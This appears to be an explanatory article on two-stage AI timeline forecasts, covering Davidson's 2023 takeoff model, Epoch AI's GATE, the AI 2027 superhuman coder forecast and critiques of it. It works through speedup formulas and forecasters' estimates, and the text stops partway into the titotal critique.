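# Two-stage AI timeline models, in which automated coding or research speeds up the search for missing insights

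## How a two-stage timeline model works

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach some high level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do almost everything. In a two-stage timeline model, the forecaster first estimates when AI will automate part of AI research, usually the programming, and then estimates how long the remaining research will take with AI labour speeding it up. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model had this structure, as did the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, and the later revisions of those forecasts.

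The second stage matters most to people who doubt that today's methods are enough. A timeline forecast has two branches. In the first, current methods are enough, and companies reach the target by continuing to enlarge and train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots. In the second, the new-paradigm branch, that effort stalls short of the target and somebody has to find at least one major new insight. The forecaster gives each branch a probability and a spread of dates, and the overall forecast is the average of the two, weighted by those probabilities.

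Nobody knows how long a missing insight will take to find. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the wait using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a situation that has lasted some number of years will last about as many again. The transformer, the design behind LLMs, was nine years old at the time of writing, so the next advance of that size should be about nine years away. Modern deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, was sixteen years old, which suggests a wait of about sixteen years for an advance that large. Alexander argued that the actual waits will probably be shorter, partly because AI systems will help with the search.

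People looking for a new paradigm write code, run experiments and read papers, so a tool that speeds up AI research should speed up their work too. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, took this view in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). He thought it especially plausible that current systems are limited by how little they learn from experience after training and by needing far more data than people do. But he was not sure that AI has to overcome either limit before it can automate most AI research, and he expected paradigm shifts soon after that automation.

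The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that current methods can automate a useful share of research, even though they fall short of the final target. The second is that this automation also speeds up the work that produces insights. A critic can reasonably doubt the second assumption, since faster programming does not obviously lead to better ideas.

### The arrival formula

Suppose the missing insight needs W years at today's pace of research, and from year t1 on AI multiplies that pace by m. By t1 the field has done t1 years' worth of the work. The remainder, W − t1, goes m times as fast. The insight therefore arrives, counting in years from today, at

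t1 + (W − t1)/m

If W is Alexander's sixteen years and AI quadruples the pace two years from now, the remaining fourteen years of work take three and a half years. The insight then arrives after five and a half years instead of sixteen.

However large the multiplier, the insight cannot arrive before t1 unless W is smaller than t1, in which case people find it unaided and the formula does not apply. Each year of delay in the first stage delays the insight by 1 − 1/m years, or nine months when m is 4. In practice the speedup builds up gradually, so the fuller models replace the constant m with a curve. The insight then arrives once the total research done, measured in years of work at the unaided pace, reaches W.

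### Dating the first stage

To estimate t1, most forecasters have extended the trend in the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR timed skilled programmers on a set of software tasks, then worked out the length of task each AI model completes at a stated success rate, typically 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human needs, regardless of how long the AI runs. One of the harder tasks, writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, takes a human about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The time horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to around three hours for GPT-5, released in 2025.

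A forecaster also needs a milestone at the far end of the trend, because a horizon in hours does not by itself mean that AI has automated anything. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the timeline study for *AI 2027*, uses the superhuman coder (SC). A company with an SC can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 coding agents for each of its research engineers, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

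That is a demanding standard, because it requires great speed and low cost as well as skill. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project changed its headline milestone to a looser one, the Automated Coder (AC). An AI counts as an AC if a present-day AI project would go as fast with the AI and no human coders as it would with its human coders and no AI. Past that point, a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The budget is again 5% of the project's computing power, but the AI doesn't have to reach the factors of 30.

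The AI Futures Project tracks two skills, coding and research taste. Research taste is the ability to set research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) codes as well as an AC and has the research taste of the best human researcher. It can automate AI research completely, which makes human researchers obsolete.

A two-stage model is most useful for the period between AC and SAR, when coding is cheap and fast but people still supply much of the judgment. If current methods lack something essential, that may well become apparent in this period. The length of the delay would then depend on how much automated programmers speed up people's search for what is missing. Some of the speedup comes well before AC, so t1 does not have to coincide with any named milestone.

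### Four different speedups

The multiplier m causes more confusion than the date. Somebody at an AI company who reports a "4x speedup" might mean any of several things:

- Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers at coding.
- Labour uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output of researchers across all their work, including reading, planning, discussion and interpreting results.
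- The research speedup multiplier is the factor by which AI speeds up progress in AI software, that is, in better algorithms and training methods. The *AI 2027* forecasters first called this the progress multiplier and later AI software R&D uplift.
- The pace of progress is how fast the capabilities of models improve from all causes, bigger computers included, relative to some earlier period.

A gain in researchers' productivity can produce a much smaller speedup in algorithmic progress. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed in 2025 that a 50% gain might produce only a 15% speedup.

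Labour uplift can also be either serial or parallel. A serial uplift of 10 is as useful as having every researcher work ten times as fast, while a parallel uplift of 10 is as useful as having ten times as many researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares serial uplift to a bubble in which a researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Serial uplift is much more useful than parallel uplift of the same size, because additional researchers get in each other's way, duplicate work and wait for one another's results. In the AI Futures Project's model, the serial multiplier for coding is roughly the square root of the parallel one, so it takes about a hundred times as many coders to match coders who are ten times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a test for claims about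 productivity. A company with a true fourfold uplift should be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI help but technical staff who work four times as fast.

### From faster coding to faster research

Amdahl's law, which comes from the design of parallel computers, is the simplest way to convert coding uplift into labour uplift. If a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding, and AI makes the coding sixteen times as fast, those 20 hours shrink to 1.25 and the other 20 stay the same. The week's work then takes 21.25 hours, a speedup of about 1.9. If coding became instantaneous, the speedup would still be only 2.

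In general, if AI makes a fraction f of the work take practically no time, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − f)

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, uses this rule. It assumes that AI had automated between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026, which gives a speedup between 1.33 and 2. At 99% automation the speedup is 100, so the last few per cent of automation raise it far more than the first half does.

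Amdahl's law is deliberately pessimistic. It treats research as a recipe with fixed proportions, so that extra code is worthless without extra thought to match. Real researchers adapt. When code becomes cheap they may try three versions of an idea instead of arguing about which is best, or build a tool they would once have done without. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The most common one, Cobb-Douglas, looks like this for a researcher who produces an amount N of code and an amount O of everything else:

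Y = N^β × O^(1−β)

Y is research output, and β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. If β is one half, producing 16 times as much code with nothing else changed multiplies output by the square root of 16, which is 4. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used this formula, also with β at one half, to estimate labour uplift from the amount of code a company's staff produce.

Cobb-Douglas builds in one particular degree of flexibility. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function lets the forecaster choose it:

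Y = [β × N^ρ + (1−β) × O^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The key parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. In Kwa's examples, a left shoe is useless without a right one, so σ is zero, while butter and margarine replace each other almost perfectly, so σ is very high. Cobb-Douglas falls between these, with σ equal to 1.

The labour uplift depends heavily on σ. If the researcher who spent half the time coding now codes sixteen times as fast, and divides the week in the best way, the labour uplift is 1.9 at σ = 0, the same as under Amdahl's law. It is 2.6 at σ = 0.5, 4 at σ = 1 and 8.5 at σ = 2. A forecaster who knows the coding uplift precisely can therefore still be wrong about the labour uplift by a factor of four.

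The same functions that combine code and thought into labour also combine labour and experiment compute into software progress. Experiment compute is the computing power that a laboratory sets aside for testing researchers' ideas. Forecasters disagree about how far labour and experiment compute can replace each other. Cotra makes the simple assumption that they combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, so the research speedup multiplier is the square root of the labour uplift. Under this assumption, a labour uplift of 4 doubles the speed of software progress.

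The last step is to work out how much faster software progress speeds up AI progress overall. Forecasters usually measure capability by effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company trains with three times the computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. In their forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress in 2024 to algorithms. With that split, doubling the speed of software progress while hardware grows at the same rate as before makes overall progress only 50% faster.

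So a coding uplift of 16 becomes a labour uplift of 4, then a research speedup multiplier of 2, and finally a pace of progress of 1.5. The one-half shares are rough guesses, but the gain typically shrinks at each step. Working in the other direction, Cotra reasoned that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have multiplied researchers' labour by roughly 4 to 9, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

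Of the four, the research speedup multiplier is the natural choice for m in the arrival formula, because the formula describes a search for new ideas, and a bigger training run does not by itself produce one. This choice is debatable. If an insight needs much thought but few experiments, the shortage of experiment compute would not hold back the search for it, and the labour uplift would be the better number, provided AI helps with that kind of thought at all.

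### Diminishing returns

Even a correct m may not last. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and each further gain in efficiency costs more work than the one before. METR's research note expresses this with a standard equation from the economics of growth. If S is the efficiency of AI software and R is research effort, counting both labour and compute, then

rate of change of S = R × S^(1−b)

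where b measures how quickly improvements get harder. Dividing by S shows that the percentage growth of efficiency is R/S^b. With b at 0.5, software that has become four times as efficient improves at half its former rate unless research effort has doubled in the meantime. The note takes b to lie between 0.3 and 1.

The original *AI 2027* timelines model did not account for this. The AI Futures Project later explained that the model implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled research output, software efficiency would grow twice as fast from then on. Under the equation above, the faster growth would be temporary. If research effort already doubles every year without help from AI, a one-time doubling provides next year's effort today. In the long run, progress is one year ahead of the old schedule but continues at the old speed.

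If the search for a missing insight follows the same law, a one-off quadrupling of research effort in year two puts the field two years ahead, and the sixteen-year insight in the earlier example arrives after about fourteen years instead of five and a half. Keeping the pace at four times its old value would require research effort to grow sixteenfold every year instead of doubling. AI could conceivably supply that growth for a while, since each better model is also better at research and a company can run many copies of it.

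## The 2023 takeoff model and its treatment of partial automation

In June 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), published *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which models what happens as AI takes over AI research task by task. Davidson (2023) wanted to know how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it, a period he called takeoff. The answer depends on how much the partly capable AI speeds up the remaining research, so his Full Takeoff Model also gives a date for AGI. The research organisation Epoch AI says in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* that it coded the model and ran the simulations. It also put a version online with settings anyone can change.

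Davidson weighted each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. He counted a task as automatable if switching it to AI would be profitable, an organisation that prioritised the switch could complete it within a year, and there was enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. By this measure, AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

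### The compute needed for AGI

The model bases its estimate of the computing power needed to train AGI on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and other biological systems to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* gives her median as about 10^35 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of computer arithmetic). Davidson raised this tenfold, to 10^36, because he thought AGI would be harder to build than AI that merely transforms the economy. The largest published training run as of July 2022 had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 300 billion times less.

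Davidson measured progress towards that figure in effective compute, with the hardware side split into price and spending:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the training run

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(software efficiency) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars)

Here g is a continuously compounded growth rate. Cotra had projected each factor along a fixed trend, whereas in Davidson's model, software and hardware improve in response to research effort, and AI supplies a growing share of that effort.

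How early AI begins to help depends on what Davidson called the effective FLOP gap. This is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess was 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

The evidence for the width of the gap is thin and supports very different estimates. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as big as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. Brain size suggests a much narrower gap. Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points. If each further 10% added as much, a brain ten times as large would gain some 120 points, which is probably more than the difference between a person who can do a fifth of all cognitive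 work and one who can do nearly all of it. On that evidence the gap is only one or two orders of magnitude. But a machine can be better than anyone at one task and useless at others, as a pocket calculator is, and the comparison with brains ignores how uneven AI's abilities are.

The gap may also be narrow because partly automating a job can create extra work for people. In one of the full report's examples, an AI can write a presentation only from a plan in a suitable format, which somebody has to produce. If most work is like this, AI will contribute little to research until shortly before it can do all of it, and a two-stage model will have almost no first stage.

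### How investment grows

Higher spending closes part of the gap without help from AI. Davidson assumed that governments and companies would "wake up" to AI's potential once it could automate about 6% of tasks, and would then increase spending quickly. After that point, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run more than doubles each year until it reaches a ceiling. Total spending on chips doubles about every three years. Spending on human software research grows by 25% a year, up from 20%, and spending on hardware research by 17%, up from about 4%.

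He took these rates from loose precedents such as wartime munitions production and American research budgets after the Second World War. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he described them as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". At these rates the effective compute of the largest training run grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so it crosses a gap of four orders of magnitude in eight years.

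### Automating half of the tasks

To add AI's own contribution, Davidson treated research as a large number of tasks and combined them with a CES function. If every task has the same weight and x is the amount of work that goes into a task, research output is

Y = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

His best guess for ρ was −0.5, which gives an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds, so tasks substitute for each other less easily than under Cobb-Douglas.

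Suppose researchers put one unit of work into every task, so that Y is 1, and AI then automates half of the tasks. The researchers move to the other half and put two units into each. If AI also puts two units into each of its tasks, Y is 2, the same as under Amdahl's law. But a laboratory can run many copies of an AI. If they put twenty units into each automated task, output rises to

Y = (0.5 × 20^(−0.5) + 0.5 × 2^(−0.5))^(−2) ≈ 4.6

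With unlimited copies, the first term disappears and Y = (0.5 × 2^(−0.5))^(−2) = 8. More AI cannot raise Y further, because people still have to do the other half.

In general, automating a fraction f of the tasks multiplies output by at least Amdahl's 1/(1 − f) and at most

1/(1 − f)^(1 − 1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.5, the exponent is 3. Davidson therefore estimated that automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by between 1.2 and 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by between 4 and about 60. The upper figures depend heavily on ρ, for which he had only indirect evidence from economics. If ρ were −2, the ceiling for automating half the tasks would be 2.8 instead of 8.

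These factors are labour uplifts. The full model's research speedup multiplier is lower because a fixed share of software research tasks is experiments that need physical computing power. Davidson also described the gain as short-term because of diminishing returns.

### How the gains feed back into research

Better software speeds up research in two ways. It makes the next training run more effective, so the resulting AI can take over more tasks. It also lets the same computers run more copies of the AI on the tasks it can already do. Hardware research has the same two effects, after a delay while factories make the new chips.

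The *Takeoff speeds report* uses a simpler, Cobb-Douglas version of the model to show when AI's contribution becomes important. If L is human labour, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers and f is the fraction of tasks that AI does, the input to software research is

I = L^(1−f) × C^f

and it grows at the rate

g(I) = (1 − f) × g(L) + f × g(C)

If human labour grows at 25% a year and effective compute at 100%, then when AI does a tenth of the tasks, it contributes 10 percentage points of growth and people contribute 22.5. The contributions are equal when AI does a fifth of the tasks. Davidson used 25% as a rough threshold but suspected that the real figure was nearer 35%, because this version of the model leaves out most bottlenecks. For hardware research, he assigned 30% of the work to physical equipment, which AI cannot replace, and arrived at about the same threshold.

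The last link is from research input to better software. Davidson assumed that each time cumulative research doubles, software efficiency doubles r times, and he set r at 1.25. He started from image recognition, where the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months while research spending grew by about 20% a year. This implies an r of about 2.5. He halved it because he expected progress towards AGI, which nobody has built before, to be slower than progress on a well-studied test. Using 2.5 instead would move the model's forecast for AGI about three years earlier. In the previous section's equation for diminishing returns, r is 1/b, so an r of 1.25 corresponds to a b of 0.8, towards the pessimistic end of METR's range.

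Once AI does all the research, software progress can keep accelerating without more computers only if r is above 1. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers double the total research done. If r is above 1, software efficiency more than doubles, and the same computers can now run more than 2,000 AI researchers. The next doubling of total research takes twice as much work but has more than twice as many workers, so it finishes sooner. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last unless the stock of computers grows. Davidson estimated an r of 5.2 for hardware, but the time it takes to make chips limits how quickly better hardware designs can speed up research.

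### What the model predicted

With the best-guess settings and no AI automation, going from 20% to 100% takes about twelve years in the Full Takeoff Model. The simple calculation gives eight years, and the full model takes longer because it includes more bottlenecks. When AI contributes to research and to the economy, the full model's time falls to five years.

Davidson's headline figure of three years comes from a Monte Carlo analysis. Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with settings drawn at random from the ranges he thought plausible. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median is shorter than five years partly because Davidson discarded settings under which AI could already have automated a noticeable share of the economy, which narrowed the typical gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. In many runs AI research was also easier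 to automate than other work, so by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it was already doing much more than 20% of the research. The median was 4.3 years when measured on research tasks alone.

The predicted date of AGI varies slightly between versions of the model. The median of the simulations was 2043, while *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical account on the model's website, gives 2045. Later writers usually quote 2040, probably because of an optional feature that lets a laboratory compensate for a smaller training run by running the finished AI for longer. This feature makes the best-guess date of 2044 about five years earlier.

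### How much of the shortening comes from partial automation

In Cotra's biological anchors model, AI does not speed up its own development, so comparing it with Davidson's model gives a rough measure of what partial automation contributes. With the same distribution of training requirements, the median date in Cotra's model was 2053, ten years later than in Davidson's. Davidson attributed about six years of the difference to AI systems that fall short of AGI, through faster research and a richer economy with more spending on chips. Faster growth in spending on training accounted for about two years. Some other features of his model push the date later.

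The size of the effect depends on the training requirement and the gap, as Davidson's best-guess scenarios show:

| FLOP to train AGI with 2020 algorithms | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Biological anchors | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the training requirement a thousandfold, from 10^36 to 10^39, delays AGI by twelve years in the older model but by only six in Davidson's. One of the dates in the last row may be a misprint, because they are twelve years apart but Davidson put the shift at eight. The gap also widens from row to row. With the training requirement held fixed, a wider gap brings AGI closer, because the AI that can do a fifth of the work is easier to build and has longer to help with the rest.

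When Davidson varied one setting at a time, the training requirement had the largest effect on the length of takeoff, followed by the gap. The penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, the returns to software research, and the relative ease of automating AI research ranked third, fourth and fifth. The strength of the bottleneck from tasks that AI cannot yet do ranked sixth. So uncertainty about how much partial automation speeds up research affects the result less than uncertainty about how far away AGI is.

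### The same model with later data

Compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had assumed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives the model's original AGI date as 2040 and says newer data moves it to the late 2020s or early 2030s. *Takeoff speeds update*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replaces the original growth rate for the effective compute of the largest models, 2.5-fold a year, with the rate Epoch AI later measured, about twelvefold a year. This correction alone moves full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

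The post also lowers the training requirement. Its central assumption is that late-2024 AI systems could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's curve puts six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation, which implies that AGI needs about 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36. With both changes, the date is late 2028. The post's scenarios give dates from 2026 to 2035, and the 2026 scenario is now clearly too fast.

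The lower requirement is the weaker of the two changes. The 2.5% is a guess from a range of 1% to 10%. The calculation also assumes that today's AI is already partway to AGI and that more of the same will cover the rest, which someone who expects a missing insight would dispute.

Partial automation speeds up AI progress much less in the updated forecast. In the central scenario, people still do most of the research in 2026 and 2027, and the pace of progress hardly changes until 2028, when AI does more than 80% of the work. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year anyway, AI quickly goes from doing some of the research to doing most of it.

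### A missing insight as additional compute

Davidson assumed that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, if experts had a few years to experiment with it. In his framework, AGI arrives through improvements to current machine learning rather than a new paradigm. The framework treats every advance in algorithms as a multiplier on effective compute. An idea that cuts the compute needed to train AGI a thousandfold raises software efficiency by the same factor, and has the same effect as using a thousand times as many chips.

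This makes insights optional in Davidson's model, because a laboratory that lacks one can buy more computers instead. In the arrival formula of the previous section, the field has to wait until somebody finds the missing idea, however many chips it has. Davidson's model also has no particular day on which an insight arrives, because software efficiency rises smoothly with total research. A forecaster who suspects that something is missing can raise the training requirement, as in the last row of the table, but this is a better way to represent a hard problem than a missing idea. The model's dates therefore apply to the branch in which current methods are enough.

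Davidson acknowledged that his model leaves out bottlenecks that could slow takeoff, including the possible need for new algorithmic paradigms. He also gave a probability of about 6% to a sudden jump in AI progress around the human level, equal to more than ten years of earlier progress.

He named several other limits. The model has no delay between developing an AI and using it, and people whose tasks AI takes over move to other work immediately. It leaves out data and training environments, which might grow more slowly than compute. Investment follows assumed growth rates rather than anyone's incentives, an approach he called "hacky". To allow for these problems, he generally lengthened his personal estimates of takeoff by about 30%, but raised his probability of a takeoff of less than a year by about ten percentage points. His median remained three years for the whole economy and was five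 years for research tasks.

### GATE

In March 2025 Epoch AI published *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), a successor that deals with some of these limits. It keeps the central loop of Davidson's model, in which investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, and automation produces growth that pays for more investment. It also keeps his assumption that the automated share of tasks depends on the amount of compute for training and running AI.

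GATE mainly changes how investment is determined. Each year, an imaginary social planner decides how much to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital, so as to give a representative household the most valuable stream of consumption over time. Investment in AI therefore rises when the expected returns justify it, rather than at a moment when the world wakes up to AI. The model also includes a cost for expanding too quickly, which represents the difficulty of building chip factories and data centres in a hurry.

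In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much compute it takes to automate each task. Real investors don't know this, so the model probably overstates early investment. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain and lets it learn from results, which Epoch AI expected to slow both investment and automation. Another setting makes the planner undervalue research whose benefits go partly to others. Users can also choose whether workers whose tasks AI takes over move smoothly to the remaining tasks, as in Davidson's model, or leave the labour force for good.

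The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE, with its median settings, gives 2034 for AGI. This is six years earlier than Davidson's model originally gave, and slightly later than most reruns of that model with new data. GATE and Davidson's model both derive the compute needed for AGI in the same way as biological anchors, so GATE's result isn't independent confirmation.

GATE treats a missing insight the same way Davidson's model does. Epoch AI acknowledged that effective compute reduces all algorithmic progress to one dimension, and that the model leaves out the availability and quality of data. Even when GATE's planner is uncertain about how much compute automation requires, the model assumes that some amount is enough. The AI Futures Project later kept the feedback between automation and research, but set the requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizons instead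 of by comparison with the brain.

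## The April 2025 superhuman coder forecast and its critics

*AI 2027* describes a fictional American company that develops a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027 and an artificial superintelligence that December. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, and published several research supplements alongside it. Two of these supplements make up a two-stage model. The timelines forecast estimates when an SC will arrive, and the takeoff forecast estimates how long the remaining research will take once a company has one.

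In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained why the team started with coding. They thought AI might improve very quickly once it automated AI research, and coding was the part of that automation they could forecast by extrapolating METR's time horizons.

### Extending the time horizon trend

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to forecast when an SC would arrive. The simpler one extends METR's time-horizon trend, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 Anthropic model with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. The forecaster must then estimate how long a horizon an SC needs and how fast the horizon will grow.

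The two forecasters disagreed widely about the required horizon. Nikola Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of working time, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought an AI that could reliably do six-month projects inside a real company would be enough, but he raised this to ten years on METR's scale because he thought METR's tasks make AI look better than it is. The tasks lack some of the difficulties of real work, such as poor feedback, and the people METR timed were slower than a company's own engineers, because many weren't experts and none knew the code beforehand. Jurkovic pointed out that these people had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might beat humans at many coding tasks long before its own horizon reached years.

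METR had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 onward, though the latter figure was based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to subexponential growth, in which each takes 10% longer. Jurkovic's probabilities were 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively.

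If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

or simply n × T when d is 1. With T at 4.5 months and d at 0.9 for the superexponential case, the median requirements give these waits from March 2025, before any help from AI:

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
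|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's stricter requirement delays the superhuman coder by more than two years if growth is exponential, but by only eight months if growth is superexponential, because the last few doublings then happen so quickly. The shape of the growth curve therefore matters more than the question on which the two forecasters disagreed most.

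The forecasters made two smaller adjustments. They added about four months because a superhuman coder must, by definition, work quickly and at low cost. They subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than their released ones.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second method, which lists what an AI would still lack after mastering RE-Bench, a set of difficult AI research engineering problems from METR, such as making a piece of code run faster. The median human score after eight hours was 0.66. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly the score they expected from the best human. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026.

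An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still be far from an SC. The problems are short and self-contained, and a scoring program tells the AI how well it is doing at any moment. The forecasters therefore defined a series of further milestones, each harder than the last, and estimated how many months each would take at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, did the same. These are the medians:

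| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Changes to very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The particular work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed at low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
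| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 42, 33 and 75 months. Only some of the numbers are based on data. For the feedback gap, Jurkovic looked at how AI did on METR's messier tasks, which are closer to real work. On tasks of more than an hour, AI's best result on messy tasks matched what it had achieved on tidy tasks seven months earlier. On shorter tasks, the lag was fifteen months. Jurkovic then guessed how much of the gap an AI would already have closed by learning to do month-long projects. The ranges are therefore very wide. Lifland's range for the first gap runs from 2 to 144 months.

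### The speedup before the milestone

All these estimates assume the 2024 pace of research, but AI will speed up research before it becomes an SC. The simulation therefore raises the research speedup multiplier, v, from about 1.1 as the AI gets closer to the milestone. Lifland's median estimate of v at the SC was 8.5 (80% range 2.5 to 40), and Jurkovic's was 5.5 (range 2 to 20).

Lifland intended the extra speed, v − 1, to grow exponentially along the way. If x is the fraction of the distance covered so far, then

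v = 1 + (v0 − 1) × [(vSC − 1)/(v0 − 1)]^x

where v0 is the multiplier at the start and vSC the multiplier at the milestone. With 1.1 and 8.5, v is only 1.87 at the halfway point. Algorithms supply only half of progress, so the overall pace is the average of v and the pace of compute growth, or (v + 1)/2 while compute grows at its old rate.

Under these assumptions, work that would take 60 months at the 2024 pace takes about 39. The first half takes 26 months and the second half 13, so the speedup matters mostly near the end. The simulation also slows progress if the SC arrives late. It halves the growth of compute from 2029 and the human contribution to algorithms from about 2028, because AI companies can't keep raising their spending and hiring at recent rates.

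### Medians and the most likely year

The forecasts for the arrival of the SC, with 80% ranges, were:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon method | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Allowing for everything else | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

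The last row gives each forecaster's actual opinion, after allowing for wars, government intervention and other things outside the models. None of the three medians in that row is 2027. The scenario's date was close to the mode, the most likely year. The mode is earlier than the median here because an SC can't arrive much sooner than expected but could arrive decades later. In Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps model, for instance, the mode was 2027 and the median was December 2028.

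According to AXRP, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing in 2024. It had moved somewhat later by publication, but changing the dates in the story would have taken a lot of work. Lifland's median was around 2031.

### FutureSearch's dissent

FutureSearch agreed with the other forecasters about when AI would master RE-Bench but disagreed about what would come afterwards. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained why in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*, whose main argument is that real engineering requires much more than writing code.

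The biggest disagreement was over feedback, which accounts for about 14 months of the difference. AI systems learn from human ratings, models that imitate those ratings, and automated tests. If a project takes people six months, it may take them about as long to produce training examples or check the result, so developing an AI that can do such projects can't go much faster. FutureSearch also noted that AI agents relied heavily on the scoring program in RE-Bench, consulting it between 25 and 37 times an hour, while human experts consulted it about three times.

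Another 10 months were for unforeseen difficulties, mainly communication. Even when people have chosen the research direction and the task is only to make one piece of code faster, a team of agents still has to decide which approach to try first, which agent does which part and how to combine the results.

FutureSearch also added eight months because it thought that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 is a different kind of task from a small edit and might need new training methods. It added another seven months for cost and speed. Lifland and Jurkovic relied on an estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about fiftyfold a year, whereas FutureSearch expected the price of running AI to fall about tenfold.

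### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast after reading through its code. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied briefly at the time and fully in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They also paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

titotal objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, an infinite number of doublings fits into a finite period, T/(1 − d), which is 45 months at the median settings. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028. Since the starting horizon doesn't appear in that expression, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would get there on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes.

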